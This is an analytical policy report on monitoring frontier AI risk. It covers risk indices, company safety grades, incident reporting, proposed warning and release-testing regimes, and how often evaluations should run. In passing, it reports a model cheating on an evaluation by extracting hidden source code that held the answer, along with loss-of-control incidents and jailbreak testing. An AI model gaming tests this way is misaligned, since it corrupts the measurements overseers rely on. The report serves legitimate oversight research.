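Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests the models themselves. It covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia set it up to fill the gap left by companies' own assessments and one-off outside tests. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025, which suggests a quarterly series but does not show whether Concordia has kept to that schedule.

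Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each area, based on a set of benchmarks. Capability benchmarks measure, for example, whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities or correct a laboratory procedure. Safety benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists 31 jailbreaking methods, and how honest it is. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for models with high capability scores and low safety scores.

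Over the year to the first report, the highest index that any model had reached went up in every area.

| Area of risk | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Chemical | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

The likely reason is that capability grew faster than safety. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Safeguards were also weak across the field. On one biological benchmark, only 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful requests. Results varied widely by developer. Indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek and Qwen rose and then fell in three of the four areas. Grok's loss-of-control index rose sharply.

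Combining the scores makes models easy to rank but hides information that a government would need. Suppose an index multiplies capability by the share of safety that is missing. A model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 50% gets 20, and so does a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 75%. The two look equally risky, but if someone defeats the safeguards, the second is twice as capable of causing harm. UK AISI's tests showed that safeguards can be defeated. Concordia partly deals with this problem by also listing the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe, which keeps the two scores separate.

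The table also cannot show a fall in risk, because it tracks the highest index reached so far. If every developer made its next models safer, the figures would stay level. To show whether risks are rising or falling, a monitor should also publish the mean or median score for models currently in use.

The best score on a benchmark that tests exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in one year, which is close to the test's ceiling. The loss-of-control index, which rose the most, relies partly on honesty as a warning sign. Dishonesty might well make a model harder to supervise, but giving false answers in a test is not itself a loss of control. The figures are sound evidence that models' scores changed during 2025. They are weaker evidence of the chance of actual harm, and the models of that year are now well behind the leading ones.

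### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assesses how responsibly companies behave. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The panel, which included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, used public documents, news reports and a survey that companies could choose to answer.

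| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower grade in the summer, and only Meta improved. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI that people can no longer control. None did better than D+ in that area. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. A permanent outside monitor is useful here because it can compare a company's current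 policy with its earlier promises and has no commercial reason to overlook the difference.

The institute calls its index biannual, though the winter and summer editions came out about seven months apart. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the winter edition on 2 December 2025, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the summer edition followed in early July. An organisation outside government can evidently keep close to a six-month schedule, at least when the work consists of reviewing documents.

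Small changes in the grades deserve little weight. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the American scale the index uses, so OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points. One reviewer's slightly lower opinion of the company could account for that. The index also rewards openness, with 10 of the 37 indicators covering information sharing. A company could raise its grade by publishing more about the same practices, while a secretive company with good safeguards would score badly. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

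### Reaching what companies know

A monitor without legal powers cannot make a company open its logs, which probably contain far more than the public sees. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. The observatory had found 698 incidents in five months of searching. The two figures measure different things, since companies also see what happens in training and testing, but they give some idea of how much an outsider misses.

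Outside experts can still do useful work once an incident becomes public. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on the institute's own scale of loss-of-control risk. A common scale lets people compare incidents at different companies. But the institute's analysts could rate only what others had disclosed, and they raised questions about how companies monitor and report such events. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, also written for the institute, Verma (2026) argues that companies tightened security quickly after that summer's incidents, while the ability to detect a loss of control fell behind AI's capabilities.

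Supporters of an outside monitor acknowledge the problem but disagree about the remedy. In their discussion of institutions, Bollinger and colleagues consider voluntary sharing by cloud and AI providers unlikely and regulation the only realistic long-term solution. In their recommendations to policymakers, however, they say compulsory disclosure is unlikely to succeed in the current political climate, and they favour incentives for voluntary sharing. The two positions are compatible if voluntary sharing comes first and legislation follows.

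The proposed model for voluntary sharing is financial firms' cooperation against fraud. Firms exchange signs of suspicious activity without disclosing confidential business information, and each benefits from the others' warnings. AI providers could have a similar motive, because they notice unusual patterns that they have no mandate to investigate. However, the financial schemes took years to attract enough members. AI companies would also often be reporting failures of their own products, whereas a bank that warns others about a fraudster is reporting an outsider's misconduct.

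Other researchers want companies to be legally required from the start to monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents, according to Eastern Eye. They also want governments to have emergency powers, including the power to restrict an AI service temporarily. Mandatory reporting would help an outside monitor only if the monitor received the reports, and it does not receive those that already go to the EU's AI Office.

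Publicity has had some effect without any law. Five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition, as Cumming reported, presumably because refusing had started to look bad. The same pressure might get companies to publish more valuable data. If each company published the number of agent sessions it ran every month and the number its own monitoring flagged, using a shared definition, an outside body could calculate rates without reading any logs, and the companies would give away few secrets. A company could still make its numbers look better by flagging less, so someone would need to audit a sample. An AI institute with access to the company could do that.

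## The case for continuous warning systems and required testing at release

Joint rounds and outside monitors both depend on companies' goodwill, because neither can compel a developer to take part or open its logs. Some researchers, governments and companies therefore want the law to require testing whenever a company releases a new model or something goes seriously wrong.

A fixed calendar can also be slow. Suppose a joint round closes its list of models in the third week of January and reports at the end of June. A model released a week after the list closes has to wait for the July round, which reports at the end of December. The first joint findings about it appear eleven months after people began using it. A special report could shorten the wait, but only if somebody suspected a problem with the model. Testing before release would give officials the results while they could still delay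 the release or ask for stronger safeguards.

### A warning system that borrows from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers the most detailed design. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to risks building up in many banks at once. Later reforms added "macro-prudential" rules, which protect the financial system as a whole. Mehta argues that AI governance now has the same problem that bank regulation had before the crisis. Companies and regulators judge one model at a time, so nobody has the job of noticing that a jailbreak discovered at one company also works at its competitors. There is also no procedure to ensure that a warning reaches the people who could act on it.

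The system would cover models that companies use internally for research, testing and production. These are often a company's most capable models, but most rules apply only once a product reaches the market. A law about releases would not cover a dangerous model that a company ran internally for months.

In the first layer, company testers, contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators would send warnings in a standard format to a government coordinator. They could report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is evading control, security breaches, or hidden flaws in a model's training. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each to a working group on cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, so it could isolate a network or revoke access without first having to decide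 who was responsible for doing so. The most severe cases would go to the US National Security Council.

In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would receive the reports, and CAISI would do the technical evaluation. Neither has the authority to demand reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that legislation could later make compulsory. Elsewhere, bodies such as UK AISI and the EU's AI Office would act as coordinators and use the same reporting format.

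The second layer decides how tightly a company must control each model, much as banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. It uses three measurements. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, with less weight for testers who lack independence or full access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to mislead it or give it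 long tasks.

Mehta illustrates the system with an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the best estimates of A and R are 0.70 and 0.15, so ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The system uses these upper values, which raise ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, while the best estimates would have put it in a lower one.

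Model X has also had too little testing, once the hours are weighted:

| Tester | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The institute would need another 1,030 hours to close the gap with its present access, or fewer than 412 with full access to the model's internals. Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. The company would have to restrict the model's network connections, stop it from writing to production software, freeze its users and tools, and allow an independent evaluation. These weights and thresholds are illustrative.

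The normal level of control depends on scores over a recent period, from weeks to a few quarters. Certain events tighten controls immediately, such as a model crossing a danger threshold the coordinator announced in advance. The coordinator also looks for patterns across companies, such as the same kind of jailbreak succeeding at two of them within one reporting period. A Capability Surge Index tracks ECAR growth across the most important developers, along with threshold crossings and agent benchmark scores. If the index rises quickly, the coordinator must decide publicly whether to tighten controls across the industry.

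The arithmetic partly defeats this purpose because A and R are relative to the industry's leader. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the upper estimate of A for Model X falls from 0.85 to 0.425 and its ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X then leaves the strictest tier, although nothing about it has changed. If every company doubled its models' autonomy together, A would stay the same. Mehta considers the relative scale an advantage because it keeps up with progress. The coordinator could lower the thresholds, and the agent benchmarks would detect some of the change, but an absolute scale would be safer.

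Companies could also improve their scores without reducing the risk, which Mehta calls the most important structural weakness. Banks did the same by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Mehta proposes standard tables for assigning A and R, disclosure of the company's figure beside the standard one, and outside audits. The red-team hours need a further rule because, at a weight of 0.3, about 3,300 hours by a company's own staff would meet the requirement without any outside tester. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work, but requiring a minimum number of independent hours would prevent this more reliably.

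Nobody has tried the system yet. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another responds. The scenarios include an insider stealing from a company's internal agent, an attack on the software used in training, and a sudden jump in capability at several companies. Observers would time how long the coordinator took to rank a report and how long an intruder went unnoticed, and compare the results with how organisations respond now. The exercises would test the reporting chain well, but they would provide much less evidence on whether models with low robustness scores cause more harm, a link the thresholds depend on.

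The comparison with banking has other limits, as Mehta acknowledges. Accountants cannot audit capability the way they audit a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. Precise ratios could give false assurance. Mehta would treat them as first estimates to correct during the pilot. That seems right, but governments should not publish them as a trend until different evaluators reliably give the same model the same score.

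### What governments and Microsoft propose

The main political versions are simpler and concentrate on the moment of release. None of them yet obliges a company to do anything.

| Version | What is binding | Who tests | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by 21 countries and the European Commission, September 2026 | Nothing, though it calls for mandatory testing | Companies, with assessment by qualified outside experts | Companies' safety measures, if they comply |
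| US testing framework, August 2026 | Nothing, since companies choose whether to take part | Federal agencies, with classified tests | Neither the framework nor its measures, as of 10 September |
| Microsoft's proposal, December 2026 | Nothing unless Congress legislates | Companies, qualified third parties and, for the most advanced models, the government | No promise in its summary to publish test results |

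The Dutch government published the joint statement on 22 September. Signatories included Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney and the European Commission's Ursula von der Leyen, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They want outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This would give governments an event-driven system, but the thresholds would have to be negotiated first.

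The statement's main weakness is that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign it. All nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in the summer come from these countries. The signatories could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, as the EU already does. But four of the non-signatories belong to the Network, so the Network could not easily treat the statement as its mandate.

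The American framework began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that, under the order, this arrangement cannot be read as a mandatory licence or permit.

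Officials finished the framework on time, but it covers only hacking, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). CAISI's separate voluntary agreements with developers also cover biological and chemical risks, and the new assessments may build on them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the test measures or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since they could help attackers or end up in training data, but these reasons do not explain why the rules must be secret too.

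The government has used more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions have since eased, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026), in which Microsoft's president complains of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The two cases show that a government can act quickly on a single event, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials would treat the next model the same way.

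OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made further voluntary commitments in a White House accord of 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the audits themselves have no deadline. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may examine it thoroughly, but does not automatically count as an independent evaluator.

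Microsoft wants to replace such arrangements with law. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, published on 8 December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would keep testing their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. Companies would also have to report defined critical incidents. Governments would receive graduated powers in advance. They could first ask for more information or tests, then impose conditions on how companies deploy a model, and if necessary restrict access to computing power.

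According to *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026), Smith wants Congress to pass such a law in the first half of 2027, including the power to halt or delay a release. Other companies agree more about testing than about that power. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as going further than Smith, because he wants a compulsory waiting period before some deployments and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about letting the government block models. This disagreement matters more than the shared support for testing, because if the government can't block a model, the company still decides whether to release it after a mandatory test.

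### What a test at release misses

A test before release cannot measure what people later do with a model, such as when people at Amazon let an agent delete a live system. A model's capabilities can also grow after release. Agents achieve more with more computing power, so if computing becomes cheaper, users will be able to get results that testers could not afford to look for, even if the model itself has not changed.

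Companies also update models after release, give them new tools and connect them to other software, so a law has to define which changes require a new test. A company could get around a narrow definition by introducing a major improvement as a series of small updates, while a broad definition would give testers more work than they could finish. Mehta's system handles this better because the coordinator recalculates ECAR whenever a model's reach changes, though the coordinator would still have to learn of each change, usually from the company. The system also never treats a highly capable model as harmless merely because the company has isolated it.

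Models from outside the scheme are the hardest case. An American law could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's trained parameters for anyone to download. Mills reports that Microsoft's plan would exempt open-weight models. If Congress followed that plan, Kimi K3 would not need a test even if an American company had made it. Mehta hopes that common minimum standards, export controls and mutual recognition of each country's assessments would discourage companies from moving to lenient countries. Agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a good deal. But the proposal leaves the problem of developers who refuse to comply for later work.

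Release tests can still help defenders prepare for models that the tests cannot cover. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so when American testers find a new hacking ability in a closed model, defenders may have several months to repair vulnerable software before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Microsoft recommends using this time to strengthen the systems at risk. That works only if the testers tell defenders what they found, and a classified programme may be slow to tell defenders outside its own country.

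Event-driven testing also produces a poor record of change over time. Releases come at irregular intervals, testers choose tasks that suit the model they are testing, and nothing prompts them to retest older models that are still widely used. After three years, a government might have 30 thorough assessments and still be unable to show whether safeguards had improved.

### Combining release tests with scheduled rounds

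Tests triggered by events and scheduled rounds could share most of their methods. Mehta's system already combines regular measurement with emergency triggers, and Microsoft asks governments for compatible test specifications and joint testing exercises. Every release test could include the same core tasks, run under the same cap on computing power, with results reported both with and without safeguards. Testers would add other tasks to suit the model. Twice a year, analysts would collect the core results, repeat the core tests on a few older models, add data on incidents and use, and publish the comparison.

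Running the core tests when models are released would save work in the six-monthly rounds. The illustrative round of eight general-purpose models included three from the previous round. If the institutes had already run the core tests on the other five at release, they would need to rerun them only on those three. Officials could also compare a new model's release results with results from earlier rounds instead of judging its score in isolation.

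Sharing staff is harder, because urgent work displaces planned work. If a joint round had relied on UK AISI's cyber team, its results would have been lost or published late because of the pause after the July incident. Each core test therefore needs a second institute that can run it, and some staff whom managers cannot reassign to emergencies.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because results from classified American tests could not go into a public series and other members of the Network might never see them. CAISI could run the open core separately under its existing agreements with developers, if those agreements allow it to publish the scores. It has already published joint results with UK AISI on Kimi K3, although anyone could download that model without a company's permission.

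If a test can legally block a product, its developer also has a reason to train the model for that test and to disclose as little as possible beyond it. Officials who approved a model might be reluctant to publish evidence that they were wrong. Many countries deal with a similar conflict in aviation, which Smith offers as an example for AI, by keeping accident investigators separate from the authority that certifies aircraft. AI institutes could likewise put different people in charge of release decisions and of publishing the trend, while the two programmes share tasks, computers and records.

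## Whether six months is often enough

Monitoring on a fixed schedule is frequent enough if the latest results still roughly describe current models when people read them. Whether they do depends on how fast the models change and how long the monitor takes to report, and evaluators have evidence on both.

### How old the latest result is

Let T be the number of months between rounds, L the number of months from testing to publication, and d the number of months in which a measured capability doubles. On publication day the newest result is already L months old. It keeps ageing until the next report replaces it T months later, so a reader who looks it up on a random day finds a result that is T/2 + L months old on average. The same sum gives the average delay for a new model, which waits T/2 months for the next round and L months for the report. During that delay, capability grows by a factor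 of

2^((T/2 + L)/d)

Suppose L is two months and d is four. With six-month rounds, the average delay is 3 + 2 = 5 months, or 1.25 doublings, during which capability grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. If capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, and the figure in the latest report is two hours, current models can probably complete tasks of nearly five hours.

| Time between rounds | Test to report | Average delay | Growth during it | Growth just before the next report |
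|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 8 months | 4.0 times | 11.3 times |
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months | 2.4 times | 4.0 times |
| 6 months | 2 weeks | 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 month | 2 months | 2.5 months | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |

The formula assumes that rounds are evenly spaced, that each round's tests happen at about the same time, that growth is steady, and that L stays the same however often rounds take place. It also gives the growth over an average delay, which is a little less than the growth averaged over all possible delays. That average is 2.5 for six-month rounds and 4.8 for annual ones. All these figures describe test scores, and a doubling in capability does not necessarily double the chance of harm.

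Cutting L by a month shortens the average delay by a month, twice as much as cutting T by a month. Reporting in two weeks instead of two months therefore shortens the average delay as much as holding twice as many rounds, although holding more rounds does more to shorten the longest wait. But if reports take two months, even continuous testing would leave readers behind by a factor of 1.4.

Institutes can report quickly on a narrow question. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network from 10 to 13 November and published the result on 1 December (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The preliminary British and American findings on Kimi K3 came out within 11 days of the model's release, according to CAISI's dates. Trends take longer to report. UK AISI estimated the cyber doubling time internally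 in February 2026 but did not publish the estimate until May.

The illustrative six-month calendar is even slower, with about 15 weeks between the middle of testing and publication. At d = 4, that raises the average growth from 2.4 times to about 3 times. Review and publication take seven of the 15 weeks. The board could save most of those seven by releasing the core scores as soon as security officials clear them and publishing the interpretation later.

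### How fast the models are changing

Four months is a reasonable value of d for cyber skills. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a given success rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon for an 80% success rate was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends, but the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software engineering tests, which use different tasks.

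These doubling times depend partly on the test settings. UK AISI had limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million made the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper. If the same adjustment applied to the 4.7-month estimate, d would fall to about 2.9 months. With six-month rounds, the average growth between a test and someone reading its results would then be 3.3 times, compared with 1.5 times at the old estimate of 8 months. The higher limit is more relevant to well-funded attackers.

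Capabilities can also jump suddenly even when the doubling time is steady. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, so the change took less than five months, short enough to fall entirely between two six-monthly rounds. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not have obtained the same results.

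Zero Energy also shows a delay that the formula leaves out. According to its list of publications, UK AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra for other behaviour by late September, but the public did not learn until December that the model could break into a hardened network. A monitor can't report a new ability until it has a test hard enough to detect it, however often it runs its existing tests.

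Open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months on UK AISI's cyber tests, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare. Six-monthly rounds, with an average delay of five months, would use up most of that time, and sometimes all of it. Annual rounds, with an average delay of eight months, would usually report too late. Six-monthly rounds with a two-week report would leave defenders between two weeks and three and a half months. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that the measured lag cannot predict whether open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI measured the lag only for cyber skills, so how long defenders have in biology remains unknown from this work.

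Companies are also releasing models faster than any round could test them. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, Google alone would release about 15 models between six-monthly rounds, while the illustrative round had room for five new models from the whole industry. But many releases change little. Neon scored only one point more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index. A monitor could therefore skip most releases, provided it could quickly identify those that bring larger changes.

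Joint monitoring would also need to track changes between releases. UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial attack that no model had completed before. A testing schedule based on product names would have missed the improvement.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the best-known argument against annual monitoring. They reviewed methods of predicting when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If this happens in the late 2020s, they argue, "annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions". Governments would need to follow several indicators in real time, including time horizons, scores on private tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. The aim is to detect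 sudden breaks in trends as well as to project existing ones forward.

The argument depends on a forecast that Sarma and colleagues do not endorse, and it leaves open which interval would be better. The measured doubling times support much the same conclusion without a forecast. At d = 4, an annual report is out of date by a factor of four on average, whether or not AI ever reaches human level at most work.

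### The case against testing more often

Shorter intervals leave less change to measure, so errors matter more. If capability doubles every four months (d = 4), it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months but by 19% in one. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). An error of that size could hide a month's progress but would distort a six-month comparison much less.

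The uncertainty in a single score can be far larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to over 14 months of growth at d = 4. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because an error in estimating a task's difficulty affects both scores. Even so, most of the month-to-month change in a series built on such estimates would be noise.

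Another source of error is cheating, where a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden shortcut instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. According to METR (2026), the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted such runs. If two rounds counted them differently, a change in scoring might be mistaken for a change in capability.

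Tests also stop being useful as models improve. Sarma and colleagues estimate that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, but recent tests have lasted much less time. UK AISI spent five months building a test range called Zero Energy, and it stopped working as a measure of success the first time it was used. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive (quoted in Constantin). METR released a larger set of software tasks at the end of January 2026 and described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In June, Mythos 5 did so well on 38 of METR's hardest tasks that the evaluators could not set an upper limit on its ability (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that skills useful for AI research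 were also becoming harder to measure.

Tests become too easy because models improve, however often the tests are used, so testing less often would not prevent this. A solved test can remain useful for a while, because a monitor could still measure speed and cost after every model had begun to solve it. The median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $429, and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at $168. The five-hour figure in the headlines came from a single run.

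More frequent testing does make leaks more likely. Each time evaluators run private tasks on a company's servers, the tasks could end up in training data, and a later model might then score well by remembering the answers. When METR tests open-weight models on its private tasks, it accepts only outside providers that keep no data. Monthly rounds would expose the same tasks six times as often as rounds every six months. Replacing the tasks would limit this risk but make results harder to compare across rounds. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which METR attributed to a slightly different mix of difficulty. To link the old results to the new ones, testers would have to run both sets of tasks in at least one round.

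Staff time also limits how often rounds can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 test runs should take roughly a day. In practice, the software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs, so the work takes at least one to two weeks per model. A single team testing eight models in turn would need 8 to 16 weeks for this one kind of test. METR has already skipped some releases because of its limited capacity. Monthly rounds would leave its staff no time to build the harder tasks that each new round needs.

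Testing for some risks more often would add little, because they change slowly or produce few events to count. Concordia AI's highest chemical risk index rose 17% in a year, or little more than 1% a month. The Global Risk Index covers only 57 tools, so in a monthly version a single rating decision would look like a trend. Workers' growing reliance on AI may take years to measure, and a monitor would learn more by following the same organisations for longer than by questioning them more often.

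### Choosing an interval for each risk

Organisers could start by deciding how far out of date a report may become. If they want capability to have no more than doubled over the average delay, then T/2 + L must equal d at most, and the longest acceptable interval is

T = 2(d − L)

With a doubling time of four months (d = 4) and a report two months after testing (L = 2), rounds would have to take place every four months. If the report took only three weeks, rounds could be six and a half months apart. With a doubling time of eight months, annual rounds would be enough even if the report took two months. But with a doubling time of 2.9 months and the same two-month wait, rounds would have to take place every seven or eight weeks, which no joint programme could sustain with tests like METR's. Six months is therefore defensible for fast-moving cyber skills only if the results come out within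 about a month of testing, or if something else covers the gaps between rounds.

Light checks could cover the months between rounds. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a study of how agents' scores rise with computing power, found that 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens each, or 20 million tokens at most, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, at up to 50 million tokens a run, for a maximum of almost 27 billion. However, the study found that how new models solve new tasks is hard to predict from limited data. A light check is good enough to decide which model deserves a full test, but the next round should go ahead even if the result is reassuring.

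The intervals below follow from this evidence, though the slower ones rest more on judgement than on measured rates of change.

| What to monitor | Suitable interval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber skills and autonomy | Light check at each major release; full comparison every six months | Capability doubles within months, but full tests are slow |
| Safeguards | Test at each major release; retest older models every six months | New models and new jailbreaks both change the result |
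| Biological tools | Full index once a year; immediate update when a restricted tool becomes open | Few tools, but access can change overnight |
| Incidents and use | Continuous collection; rates published every six months | Single months contain too few comparable cases |
| Reliance on AI at work | Yearly study of the same organisations | Habits change slowly |

General-purpose models complicate the biological row. UK AISI found that they passed the average score of biologists with doctorates on one of its question sets in 2024 and have since far exceeded it. Repeating those questions every month would reveal little about whether a novice could now do dangerous laboratory work. An uplift study could show this, but it takes too long to repeat in every round. Its results should be added to the series when they are ready, while the quicker tests of general-purpose models keep to the six-month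 schedule.

The organisers should recalculate d for each risk once a year and shorten the interval if the delay has become too long. Moving from six months to three would be better than moving to four or five, because every second round would still fall on one of the original dates. Analysts could then continue the six-month series without a break and publish the extra rounds separately until they knew how noisy those were.

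## Whether countries and outside researchers can test together on equal terms

AI institutes can hold joint rounds only if they can agree on the tests, get access to the same models and run them the same way. The Network has tried this three times on a small scale. Its members finished each exercise within months and learned a lot about testing methods, but a few institutes did most of the work of running the models.

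### Three exercises in nine months

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pilot of shared testing | Safety in different languages; cyber skills | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyber skills |
| Models under test | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Unnamed, both open and closed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
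| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Others recorded as running models | None | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

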